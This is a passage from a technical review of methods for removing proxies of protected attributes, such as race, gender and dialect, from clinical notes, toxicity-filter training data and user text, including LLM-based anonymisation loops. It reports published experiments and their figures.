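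On a measure that weighs the two kinds of error against each other, though, including race helped Hispanic and Asian patients but made the result slightly worse for Black and White patients. The estimates are also uncertain, with a 95% interval for the 12.0% that runs from 6.0% to 18.6%. And race may stand in for unequal access to care, which a hospital would do better to measure directly. For notes, the experiment suggests that a proxy can contain information about real risk even when its link to race comes from social conditions rather than biology.

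#### How much of a note is medically necessary

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that complete privacy and useful notes are incompatible, because a person's identity affects their health and their health appears in the notes. Using notes from 170,283 patients, they trained BERT to predict which part of New York a patient lived in. Its AUROC was 0.83 with the original notes, 0.78 with notes stripped of names, addresses and other identifiers by software, and 0.59 with the diagnosis alone.

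A diagnosis reveals a little about where a patient lives, but most of the signal came from the rest of the note. Some of that text, such as mentions of hobbies, could be removed without affecting treatment. But the rest of the note also includes symptoms and medicines, and the experiment doesn't separate their contribution from that of the hobbies.

Removing only the explicit words for a patient's sex may do little harm to a model's medical accuracy. Duong and colleagues tested this with an editor that replaced words like "he" with neutral ones where it could and masked the rest. GPT-4o-mini answered 73.0% of the exam questions correctly both before and after the edit. After the edit, it could still distinguish male from female patients with an AUROC of about 0.73, so the proxies that the editor left behind may have helped it choose the right diagnosis.

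## Toxic-comment filters: deleting identity words from the training data

Websites use toxicity classifiers to find abusive comments, which moderators or software then remove. The protected attribute often belongs to the people a comment is about rather than its writer. A comment about gay people can be friendly or abusive, so a filter shouldn't treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. To prevent this, developers can use the decision version of the loop, which finds the identity words that raise the toxicity score and deletes them from the training data.

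### Harmless sentences that score as toxic

*NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of the problem. A toxicity classifier gave "I like this city! There are many black people!" a 0.53 probability of being toxic. A sentence in favour of same-sex marriage scored 0.62, and "This city is incredibly modern! If you are gay, you are not judged" scored 0.88.

The likely cause is the training data. Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, found that "gay" appears in 0.5% of all comments in a collection from Wikipedia's discussion pages, but in 3% of the toxic ones. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, put the toxic share of the training comments at 9.7%. Together these figures give

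P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.097 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

Roughly 58% of the comments with "gay" are toxic, compared with about 10% of all comments. The word helps predict toxicity in this collection because commenters often use it as an insult. But a filter that relies on it will also block gay people's comments about their own lives.

### One round of deletion with NLPGuard

Greco and colleagues' method, NLPGuard, works as follows.

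1. Run the classifier on a collection of comments and use integrated gradients to score every word in the comments it labels toxic.
2. Average each word's scores over all its occurrences and keep the 400 words with the highest averages.
3. Ask a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which of these words refer to a characteristic protected by the UK's Equality Act 2010, such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation.
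4. Edit the training data to reduce the influence of those words.
5. Train a new classifier on the edited data, then repeat the first three steps to count the protected words in its own top 400.

One test of the method used Detoxify, a BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. GPT-3.5 marked 93 of the classifier's 400 most influential words as protected. Two experts marked 72 and 66, and crowd workers marked 108. A dictionary of 51 identity terms from earlier research matched only 9 of the 400. A developer who deleted only the dictionary's terms from the training data would have missed most of the protected words, including proxies such as "headscarf". However, the ranking uses averages, so a rare word can rank as high as a common one, and the nine dictionary words may have caused a disproportionately large share of the mistakes.

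Greco and colleagues tried five ways of editing the training data.

| Edit | Macro F1 for toxicity | Protected words in the top 400 | Also on the first list | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.815 | 93 | – | – |
| Delete every comment with a marked word | 0.816 | 37 | 16 | 21 |
| Delete the marked words | 0.828 | 40 | 21 | 19 |
| Replace them with broader terms | 0.812 | 51 | 32 | 19 |
| Replace them with a similar word | 0.812 | 56 | 36 | 20 |
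| Add copies of the comments with similar words | 0.783 | 80 | 50 | 30 |

The two kinds of deletion worked best, and neither lowered macro F1. Greco and colleagues found that the new classifiers labelled fewer harmless comments as toxic, as expected if identity words had been causing false alarms. Replacing the words with similar ones worked less well, perhaps because the replacements often refer to other protected groups.

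### Where the new words come from

About half the protected words that remained after deletion were not on the first list. The new classifier may have relied on substitutes, as with "ballet" and "recital". But some words would have joined the list anyway, because it always has 400 places and lower-ranked words move up when deleted words drop out.

After word deletion, 72 of the 93 protected words had left the top 400. Protected words made up 23% of the original list. If the 72 empty places were filled at the same rate, roughly 17 of the new words would be protected, even if the classifier treated them exactly as before. The actual number was 19, so the count is only weak evidence of substitution.

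Greco and colleagues also applied word deletion to company reviews, occupations and sentiment. The last column of the table gives the expected number of new words, calculated the same way.

| Task | Protected words before | After | New | Expected new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity in Wikipedia comments | 93 of 400 | 40 | 19 | 17 |
| Toxicity in company reviews | 76 of 400 | 19 | 8 | 12 |
| Recognising nurses' biographies | 43 of 400 | 27 | 9 | 3 |
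| Recognising physicians' biographies | 24 of 400 | 16 | 13 | 1 |
| Negative sentiment | 16 of 200 | 16 | 14 | 1 |
| Positive sentiment | 11 of 200 | 11 | 9 | Under 1 |

The evidence for a replacement effect is much stronger for physicians and for sentiment than for toxic comments. In the sentiment experiment, which used tweets and Reddit comments about the 2019 Indian election, deletion removed nearly all the original protected words from the lists, but the total number of protected words didn't change. Retraining a classifier can also change its word ranking by chance. Retraining on the unedited data and counting the new words would show how many appear by chance.

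The researchers may have created some of the new cues when they edited the sentiment data. They deleted words on the negative list only from negative texts, and those on the positive list only from positive texts. A word deleted from the negative texts then appears only in neutral and positive ones, so it becomes evidence that a text isn't negative. This is the same mistake as deleting "warm" only from women's recommendation letters. Some words may have moved from one list to the other as a result.

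#### What further rounds could do

Greco and colleagues ran only one round of deletion. A second round on the Wikipedia comments could delete the 19 new words, but it couldn't help with the 21 old ones, because the training data no longer contain them. As with "she" in the biographies, a developer would also have to delete those 21 words from incoming comments.

In the first round, one new protected word appeared for every five deleted. If that ratio held, about four new words would appear after the second round and about one after the third. But in the negative sentiment list, 14 new words appeared after 16 were deleted. At that rate, it would take about five rounds to halve the number.

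Later rounds may also delete more words that only sometimes refer to a protected group. "Black" can describe a person in one comment and a desk in another, but NLPGuard deletes it from both. When Greco and colleagues gave the language model up to ten example sentences for each word, only 75% of its judgements matched those it had made without context.

#### Why the number of protected words is not enough

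Greco and colleagues didn't measure residual predictability, or how well a new model could predict which group an edited comment is about. They counted only words that GPT-3.5 recognises as protected, so their count would probably miss a cue like "npi" in the biographies. The count also gives a word that appears in thousands of comments the same weight as one that appears in three.

The number of protected words a classifier relies on also does not measure whether the filter treats groups more equally. A classifier could rely on 40 protected words and make few mistakes, or rely on one and block every comment that contains it. Measuring equal treatment requires comparing how often the filter labels harmless comments about different groups as toxic.

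### Why scrubbing can fail with a pretrained model

Panda and colleagues made this comparison with BERT, which they fine-tuned on the Wikipedia comments and tested on 89,000 artificial sentences. They created the sentences by inserting 50 identity words into the same toxic and harmless templates. Before any debiasing, BERT labelled nearly every harmless sentence containing "gay" or "homosexual" as toxic.

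They then tried masking only the identity words in the training data, and masking their proxies as well. To find proxies, they calculated how often each word occurs with an identity word, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

nPMI(x, y) = log[ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ] / ( −log p(x, y) )

Here *p(x)* is the share of texts that contain word *x*, and *p(x, y)* is the share that contain both words. The score is 1 if the words always occur together, 0 if they are independent, and close to −1 if they almost never occur together. For example, if two words each occur in 1% of comments and occur together in 0.5%, their score is about 0.74. The method, called D-Bias, masks every word whose score with any identity word reaches a chosen threshold.

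The table gives the average false positive rate over the identity groups. The spread is the standard deviation between groups.

| Masked in the training data | False positives, artificial sentences | Spread | False positives, real comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.3% | 23.9 points | 3.6% |
| Identity words | 7.7% | 24.2 points | 3.4% |
| A random 30% of words | 7.7% | 23.8 points | 4.9% |
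| Identity words and proxies | 1.8% | 6.5 points | 1.7% |

Masking only the identity words made practically no difference. Panda and colleagues suggest that pretraining is the reason. During pretraining, BERT learns to guess masked words from their context, so it associates "gay" with words that often appear near it. When it is then fine-tuned on scrubbed comments, it learns that those other words are toxic, and the association carries over to "gay". They cite earlier work in which scrubbing did reduce bias in a model without pretraining. The explanation is plausible, but they tested only BERT and did not isolate this mechanism.

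The artificial sentences must still have contained the identity words during testing, because masking them would have made sentences from the same template identical and the spread about zero. So the experiment shows that the classifier still reacted to "gay" itself, although the word was missing from its fine-tuning data. It doesn't show that BERT inferred the group from other words in the sentence.

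Masking proxies can also make the filter miss abuse. In these comments, the words most closely associated with "gay" include slurs, "sucks" and "die", which are often real evidence of abuse. On the real comments, average accuracy across groups fell from 90.7% to 89.8% even though false positives halved, so the filter probably missed more abuse. The remaining bias for "gay" is uncertain, because the paper gives a false positive rate of 38% in one place and about 18% in another. The lower figure fits better with the reported accuracy of 83%, because about half the sentences were harmless and a 38% false positive rate would have limited accuracy to about 81%.

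The same methods gave a different result on the biographies, where scrubbing reduced the root-mean-square gap in true positive rates between men and women from 14.5 points to 10.3, and masking proxies reduced it to 8.8. Masking 30% of words at random reduced it to 11.0, almost as much as scrubbing did, so some of the improvement may come from making the classifier rely less on any single word.

### Dialect as a proxy for race

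A filter can also treat writers unequally when their comments mention no group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not limited to them. The dialect is a proxy for the writer's race. Perspective, a public toxicity tool, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, though speakers of the dialect consider both harmless.

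Sap and colleagues used a program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. In one widely used collection of labelled tweets, the estimated probability of African American English correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42. A classifier trained on that collection wrongly labelled as offensive 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. With another collection, the false positive rates for "abusive" were 26.0% for African American English and 4.5% for White-aligned English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews later work by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, who found bias in the same direction in all five Twitter collections they tested.

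Deleting identity words wouldn't help with bias against African American English, since a tweet can be in the dialect without containing any. Deleting the words typical of the dialect would remove some real evidence of abuse, and differences in grammar would remain.

The labels are also biased, and deleting words from a comment doesn't correct a wrong label. Sap and colleagues asked people to rate 1,351 tweets. Raters given no information about dialect or race said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when raters were told the tweet's likely dialect and 30.1% when they were prompted to think about the writer's likely race. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) linked ratings of the dialect to raters' racist beliefs but found no effect of their race.

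In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared several remedies. One trains the main classifier together with a simple model that receives only the estimated dialect. The simple model accounts for whatever dialect predicts, so training puts less pressure on the main classifier to learn it. Another trains only on the third of the tweets that are hardest for a model to classify, on the theory that easy examples contain misleading cues.

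The researchers also tried changing the labels. They took tweets in African American English that were labelled toxic and used GPT-3 to rewrite them in White-aligned English. If a classifier judged the new version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. They relabelled 954 of 8,260 tweets this way.

| Training | False positives, African American English | Flagged tweets, African American writers | Flagged tweets, White writers | Ratio |
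|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| With a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 1.60 |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

Training on the hardest tweets reduced false positives for the dialect but increased the ratio between African American and White writers. Reducing measured dialect bias therefore doesn't guarantee less racial bias. Correcting the labels worked best on both measures, even though the correction was crude. When the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels, they agreed with 84% on average. They advise against correcting labels this way in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English.

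The false positive rates in the table may be too low, because they depend on the original labels. If raters labeled a harmless tweet toxic and the classifier did too, the classifier's error counts as a correct answer.

Adversarial training may also help, but reports differ on how much. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, say it substantially reduced false positives for the dialect with little loss of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues describe the same work as showing only small improvements in fairness.

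### Lowering a word's influence during training

Deleting "gay" also removes information about what a comment is discussing. Liu and Avci keep the word but penalise the classifier for relying on it. They add a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = classification loss + λ Σ aᵢ², summed over the identity words in the comment

Here *aᵢ* is the integrated-gradients score of word *i*, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. The classifier can still use the rest of the sentence, but its loss increases whenever an identity word contributes to the prediction. With this method, the toxicity probability of "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, almost the same as the 0.144 for "I am straight".

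They compared the penalty with replacing every identity word with a single placeholder. The inequality score in the table adds up how far each identity group's false positive rate is from the overall rate on artificial sentences.

| Method | F1 on real comments | AUROC on artificial sentences | Inequality in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| Placeholder | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
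| Penalty | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 |

The placeholder removes the inequality almost by definition, because it turns "I am gay" and "I am straight" into the same sentence, but it also lowers F1 on real comments considerably. The penalty equalizes false positives nearly as well without that loss, although it increased training time from 1 minute to 30 minutes.

Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier may overlook comments that use an identity word as an insult. A person also has to list the words in advance, so proxies missing from the list keep their influence. The artificial sentences can't reveal that influence, because they differ only in the identity word. Liu and Avci's network had no pretraining, so it didn't start with the associations that Panda and colleagues blame for the failure of scrubbing.

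*Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a model instead of a list to identify which words to penalise. This model is first trained to select the words in a comment that best predict the gender of the people mentioned. Each word gets a "bias energy" of −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model selects it. A word selected with a probability of 0.5 has an energy of 0.7, and one selected with a probability of 0.9 has an energy of 2.3. A second model is then trained to select the words it needs to predict toxicity, with a penalty for selecting words whose bias energy is above a set limit.

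In one comment about attacks on civilians, the original model used "mother" to predict toxicity, probably because the word occurs in common insults. The debiased model no longer used that word. In another comment, the debiased model stopped using "lip" but still used "homosexuals", which He and colleagues considered relevant to whether the comment was toxic.

On comments that mention gender, F1 for toxicity stayed at 0.73 while F1 for predicting gender fell from 0.56 to 0.37. Adversarial training reduced F1 for gender to 0.22 but also reduced F1 for toxicity to 0.46. On the biographies, occupation accuracy fell only from 81% to 80%, while F1 for gender fell from 0.98 to 0.38.

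He and colleagues measured gender with a classifier they had already trained. This was a fixed-model test, so a newly trained classifier might do better. If the 0.38 is a macro F1, it is close to the 0.35 that would result from labeling everyone in the biographies a man. The result for decisions is stronger evidence because the root-mean-square gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 18.4 points to 5.4.

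### Dropping features and averaging the models

*Making ML fairer through explanations, feature dropout, and aggregation* (Alves, Bernier and colleagues, 2021) presents FixOut, which combines several models that each ignore different features. FixOut grew out of *LimeOut* (2020), which used the attribution method LIME. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to similar inputs.

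With FixOut, a developer lists the sensitive features and uses LIME or SHAP to find the features that matter most to the model. If at least two sensitive features are among them, FixOut trains a new model for each one that leaves out that feature, and another model that leaves out all of these sensitive features. It then averages the predictions of all the new models.

In an example with German credit records, the original model was right 78.3% of the time. Dropping both sensitive features near the top of its ranking lowered accuracy to 77.3%, but averaging the three new models gave 78.6%. The contribution of being a foreign worker fell from 2.66 to 0.45. The 0.3-point gain in accuracy is probably due to chance, since the average accuracy for this type of model was 77.2% before FixOut and 76.9% after.

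Averaging works less well for a long list of words. With *n* sensitive features, FixOut trains *n* + 1 models, and each feature is missing from only two of them. The share of models that still use it is therefore

(n − 1) / (n + 1)

With two sensitive features, one of FixOut's three models still uses each feature. With the 93 words from NLPGuard, 92 of 94 models would use each word, so a simple average would hardly reduce its influence. Dropping words in groups would avoid this, and Alves and colleagues planned to study removing different combinations. FixOut also doesn't act on a model that has only one sensitive feature among its most important features, however much the model depends on it.

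### Using attribution scores to detect and reduce bias

Wang and colleagues used two collections of online comments to test whether attribution scores can help make a filter fairer. They measured bias by how much a prediction changed when they replaced identity words with those of other groups.

The better attribution methods were good at detecting biased predictions. For 4,000 predictions about comments that mentioned race, the researchers flagged the half with the highest scores from a gradient method. The average change was 5.02 points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the rest. They also asked language models whether each prediction was biased. The small model Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 predictions, which had changed less on average than those it didn't flag. The larger GPT-OSS-120B did better, with an average change of 4.42 points for the predictions it flagged and 2.35 for the rest, but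 it was still worse than the gradient method.

Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers with a penalty on attribution scores for identity words, much as Liu and Avci did. The penalty consistently reduced differences between groups in how often the classifier missed toxic comments, often with little or no loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by looking at both fairness and accuracy. They think this is why their results were better than those of earlier researchers who had looked only at accuracy.

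Attribution scores were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models, and measuring bias directly on a small validation set worked better. Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing changes how a model's attributions behave, so scores from before and after are hard to compare. This is a problem for NLPGuard, which measures success by comparing the top 400 words of two classifiers. A fall from 93 protected words to 40 may reflect a real improvement, but testing both classifiers on harmless comments about each group would be more direct.

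Some attribution methods also become less useful once a classifier is trained to score well on them. After Wang and colleagues penalised attention to identity words, attention was much worse at detecting the remaining bias. Occlusion and most of the gradient methods that summarise scores by magnitude still worked. A developer who uses one attribution method in training should therefore check the result with another. But this check covers only the identity words on the list, so it wouldn't detect a filter that penalises African American English.

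## Language models that infer the attribute from neutralised text

As the tests with artificial résumés showed, a large language model can infer gender without training on labelled texts. If an obituary mentions flying a bomber in 1943, the model can use what it has learned about the war from other texts to guess that the subject was a man. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) found that pretrained models can infer personal attributes from ordinary text, and that common ways of anonymising text don't prevent this.

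The deletion loop can miss clues that a language model can use to infer the attribute, because it ranks words using only one collection of texts. A word has to occur fairly often in that collection before a small classifier can give it a high score, so a single mention of a bomber would never reach the top of the list.

### Biographies and obituaries rewritten in three steps

In *Bias Aware AI*, a student report from the University at Buffalo, Saran and George tested how well models could predict gender from text after each of a series of cumulative edits. They used two collections of Wikipedia biographies and one of *New York Times* obituaries, and labelled each person's gender by counting pronouns.

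1. Replace titles such as "Mr." and "Mrs." with "Mx."
2. Replace gendered pronouns with "they", "them" and "their".
3. Replace the subject's name with "This person", and gendered nouns with neutral ones, such as "performer" for "actress".

Two classifiers, BERT and a logistic regression on word frequencies, were trained to predict gender. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with no training on the task, was prompted to guess the gender and explain its answer. The table gives accuracy after the third step.

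| Collection | Texts | Always "man" | Word frequencies | BERT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Wikipedia biographies | 728,321 | 83% | 86.5% | 88.2% | 82.8% |
| Longer Wikipedia biographies | 99,994 | 70% | 92.7% | 87.7% | – |
| Obituaries | 26,661 | 82% | 89.2% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

The most striking result is BERT's 96.4% accuracy on the obituaries, where always answering "man" would give 82%. BERT's accuracy had been 96.5% after the first step, so neutralising pronouns, names and nouns made almost no difference.

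Some of this 96.4% accuracy probably comes from names that the software missed rather than from proxies. When the researchers' program couldn't find a name, it replaced the first two words of the text, which would leave part of a longer name in place. Leftover names were the main evidence in 21% of a sample of Llama 2's explanations, and BERT could have used them too.

Saran and George describe Llama 2's 82.8% accuracy on the short biographies as well above chance, but always answering "man" would score 83%. Llama 2 may still have inferred gender from the text. Nobody had told it that most of the biographies were about men, and a model that is right about 83% of the men and 83% of the women has the same overall accuracy as a program that always answers "man". Separate figures for men and women would show which of these two Llama 2 more closely resembled.

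The trained classifiers outperformed Llama 2 on both collections where all three were tested. Llama 2 is several generations old, but the result suggests that a language model's guess shouldn't replace the retrained test when labelled texts are available. The two methods can detect different cues, so it makes sense for a developer to run both.

#### What Llama 2 gave as its reasons

The researchers sorted 1,200 of Llama 2's explanations into six groups. The largest, at 28%, relied on career stereotypes, as with a farmer who became a senator. Another 19% relied on when and where someone lived, and 9% on male-dominated institutions. In one case, Llama 2 predicted that a footballer in the Russian second division was a man because women's football is less common there. A word list would have to include "Russian" or "division" to hide that cue, though neither word is a strong clue to gender in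 most biographies.

A model's explanation doesn't always give the real cause of its answer, so these percentages are a rough guide. But they suggest that even the neutral replacements can affect the guess. In 12% of the explanations, Llama 2 took "they" as a sign of a man. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) describes a similar tendency in a model reading fiction, which chose the masculine about twice as often as the feminine when it treated "person" or "people" as gendered. Most of these biographies are of men, so a model that assumes "This person" is a man will usually be right without finding any proxy.

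### How "performer" took over from "actress"

Before the third step neutralised the nouns, "actress" was one of the word-frequency classifier's strongest predictors of a woman, and "actor" predicted a man. That step replaced both with "performer", which then predicted a woman.

Saran and George conclude that the classifier learned to treat the neutral word as a stand-in for the gendered one. A simpler explanation is that acting is more common in the women's biographies. Suppose "actor" occurs in 5% of men's biographies and "actress" in 10% of women's. If "performer" replaces both words, it occurs at those same rates, so it is still evidence of a woman. The same thing happened with "women" in the neutralised recommendation letters. "Child", which replaced "son" and "daughter", also became a weak sign of a woman.

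The exact weights are unreliable. One table lists "performer" with a weight towards each gender, although a single logistic regression assigns each word only one weight. "Wife" is listed in one place as a strong sign of a man and in another as a strong sign of a woman.

### "Air force" and "world war"

After the second step, "air" and "world" were among the words that most strongly predicted that an obituary was a man's. To find out why, Saran and George counted the phrases containing these words. Military phrases such as "air force" appeared 56 times as often in men's obituaries as in women's, while neutral phrases such as "fresh air" appeared only 1.6 times as often. These ratios use raw counts, and there were about 4.6 times as many obituaries of men as of women, so the table converts the counts to rates.

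| Word or phrase | Per 100 men's obituaries | Per 100 women's obituaries |
|---|---|---|
| "air", any use | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| "air force", "air corps" and other military phrases | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| "fresh air", "on the air" and similar phrases | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| "world", any use | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| "world war" | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| "around the world" and similar phrases | 0.5 | 1.7 |

"Air" by itself is less than twice as common in men's obituaries as in women's, but the military phrases are about 12 times as common. The neutral uses, which the researchers call balanced, are about three times as common in women's obituaries. A single score for "air" therefore mixes a strong sign of a man with a weaker sign of a woman, and understates how much the phrases reveal.

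The researchers attribute 56% of the uses of "world" in men's obituaries to war. They seem to have counted "world war ii" twice, once by itself and once as part of "world war". Without the double counting, the share is about 28%, so war explains less of the word's effect than they suggest.

A loop that ranks single words would delete "air" even from "fresh air" and leave "force" behind as a proxy. Saran and George recommend removing the military phrases instead. That keeps harmless uses such as "fresh air", but it also removes the fact that someone served in the air force, which may have been the main event of their life.

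### Guessing, explaining and rewriting

A language model that can find such clues can also help remove them. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) developed a loop with two roles, both of which the same model can play.

1. The guesser reads the text, infers the writer's personal attributes, and names its evidence.
2. The editor receives the guesses and the evidence, then removes the passages responsible or makes them vaguer.
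3. The guesser tries again with only the new version. The loop ends when it can't infer any of the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

*AgentStealth* (2025) gives an example from a similar system. A commenter enjoys travelling with "my husband", which reveals that the commenter is married. The editor changes this to "a partner", but the guesser still infers a relationship. When the editor changes it again, to "others", the guesser is no longer confident. A deletion loop would have removed "husband" and left a gap after "my".

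Staab and colleagues tested their loop on Reddit comments by 426 people. Human readers had labelled eight attributes, including age, sex, location and occupation. GPT-4 edited the comments and then predicted the attributes from the edited text.

| Text | Attributes inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| Names, places and similar details masked by a Microsoft tool | 66.3% |
| Three rounds of rewriting | 45.3% |
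| Five rounds of rewriting | 41.6% |

When anonymising the comments, GPT-4 removed less in five rounds without the guesser's feedback than in two rounds with it. The guesser can point out clues that a list of sensitive words would miss. For instance, one commenter mentioned walking over to see "left shark" after final exams, which reveals that the writer was in Glendale, where a dancer in a shark costume became famous during the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show.

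The loop hides precise facts better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 identified 1.3% of cities but still 46.1% of countries. Gender is also a broad category, with many possible clues. In some cases, the editor removed every reference to the writer being a woman, but GPT-4 still guessed her gender correctly because she was writing about shades of lipstick.

Staab and colleagues aren't sure whether to count the attribute as anonymised in such a case. It isn't under the definition of residual predictability, because lipstick is a proxy for gender, as "ballet" is. But hiding gender would mean changing the subject of the comment.

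#### Comparison with deletion by attribution

The drop in the Reddit experiment is far larger than the few points that DistilBERT lost when Alexander and colleagues masked 60 words in the recommendation letters. But much of that drop comes from attributes such as location, which people often state openly and which have many possible values. GPT-4 also wasn't trained on the rewritten comments, whereas DistilBERT was trained on the masked letters, so the two experiments can't show which method hides gender better.

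Unlike a fixed word list, rewriting can take context into account. But it needs several calls to a language model for each text, and the list of evidence from the model that guesses the attribute may be incomplete.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*. They gave the editor the guesser's step-by-step reasoning and a list of words ranked by how much attention Llama 2 gave each one just before the model guessed an attribute. They then tested the rewritten texts with GPT-3.5.

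| Added to the basic loop | Attributes inferred correctly | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.1% | 91.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.4% | 86.8 |
| Ranked words | 31.6% | not given |
| Both | 26.9% | 80.8 |

The two additions lowered accuracy by similar amounts and lowered it further when combined, so the word ranking seems to identify clues that the reasoning does not. The improvement came with a drop of about 11 points in the utility score, a language model's rating of readability, preserved meaning and freedom from invented details.

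The combined method reduced Llama 2's accuracy at inferring gender from 79.3% to 52.8%, and at inferring location from 73.6% to 6.9%. A random guess between two genders is right half the time, so 52.8% may mean that the text contained almost no clues to gender that this model could use. The researchers instead see the smaller drop for gender as a sign that anonymisation can't fully protect attributes with few possible values.

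### How much meaning the rewriting loses

Rewritten comments are easier to read than masked ones. In a study by Staab and colleagues, 50 participants rated the readability of rewritten comments at 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for comments masked by the Microsoft tool. The scores for preserved meaning were 0.73 and 0.47. But the meaning score fell with each round of rewriting, from 0.79 after the first to 0.67 after the third.

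The loss can be much worse when a small model does the editing. A model that runs on the user's own computer avoids sending private text to a company, but it often reports clues that aren't in the text, and the editor then removes harmless details. *Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds a third role, a checker that decides whether the text supports each guess. If no guess passes the check, the loop stops.

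They measure the price of privacy as

price = utility lost / reduction in the share of attributes inferred correctly

The table shows results for 525 synthetic conversations, with the large model DeepSeek-V3.2 as the final reader. The last column is the result of applying the formula to the overall results.

| Editor | Attributes inferred correctly | Meaning (out of 10) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
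| None | 44.4% | 10.0 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.5% | 3.5 | 1.08 |
| Llama 3 8B with checker | 21.3% | 7.1 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.6% | 5.4 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with checker | 20.9% | 7.8 | 0.32 |

The checker roughly halved the loss from editing for both models while reducing privacy only slightly, so even the large model had been making many edits that hid almost nothing. With Llama 3, the checker recognised 95% of the clues that human judges considered real, but only 58% of the clues it accepted were real by their judgement.

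Anonymising a text can also make it less useful, even if it stays readable. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) compares original and anonymised transcripts of companies' earnings calls. Scores that GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini extracted from the anonymised transcripts were worse at predicting credit downgrades than scores from the originals. The equivalent test for a résumé would be whether its neutralised version still predicts how well the applicant does the job.

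### Whether the text holds against a stronger model

The guesser in the loop may be weaker than the model that later reads the text. Yan and colleagues tested this by giving the same rewritten texts to several readers. The table shows their results for the basic loop on synthetic online comments.

| Reader | Original | Edited with GPT-3.5 | Edited with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.9% | 30.7% | 27.8% |
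| GPT-3.5 | 57.1% | 40.0% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.6% | 45.9% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5% | 47.6% | 43.9% |

Most of the protection carried over to stronger models. Editing the texts with GPT-3.5 reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. But Gemini still inferred 47.6% of the attributes, compared with 40.0% for GPT-3.5, so a developer who tested only with GPT-3.5 would underestimate what the texts reveal.

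Staab and colleagues found a similar problem when weaker models read the text. GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3 Opus gave much the same results for the first four rounds, but after the fifth, GPT-4 overestimated the protection from its own edits by about four points. After several rounds, a model may have removed the clues it can detect and left those that another model would use.

#### Removing a clue or disguising it

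The difference between readers can be larger when developers train an editor to defeat a particular guesser. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The reward for privacy was

0.7 × (share of attributes without a confident guess) + 0.3 × (1 − average confidence of the guesses)

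This penalises every confident guess, whether right or wrong. A separate part of the reward covers readability and meaning, and very short or inaccurate rewrites are penalised.

Another version of the reward penalised only correct guesses. The editor then learned to reword a clue just enough to make the guesser wrong, while leaving the information in the text. On a harder set of texts, GLM-5, a stronger model, inferred 43.0% of the attributes after this training, compared with 37.7% with the original reward. Lighter editing may explain some of the difference, because the utility score was also higher. The result is still a reason not to train an editor only to make one model guess wrong.

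Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh also ran the guess-and-rewrite loop with newer models. The table shows GLM-5's accuracy for gender only, while the scores for preserved meaning cover all the texts.

| Editor | Gender, main set | Meaning, main set | Gender, hard set | Meaning, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 1.000 | 100% | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.8% | 0.750 | 73.8% | 0.722 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.0% | 0.755 | 57.1% | 0.678 |
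| Qwen3 | 62.3% | 0.873 | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| GRASP, most private version | 25.0% | 0.421 | 50.0% | 0.360 |

The results for gender are much less certain than those for all the attributes together. The percentages seem to be based on about 60 texts in the main set and 42 in the hard set, so a difference of a few points between editors means little. The hard set contains contextual clues rather than explicit statements, and Gemini's edits left gender much easier to infer there than in the main set.

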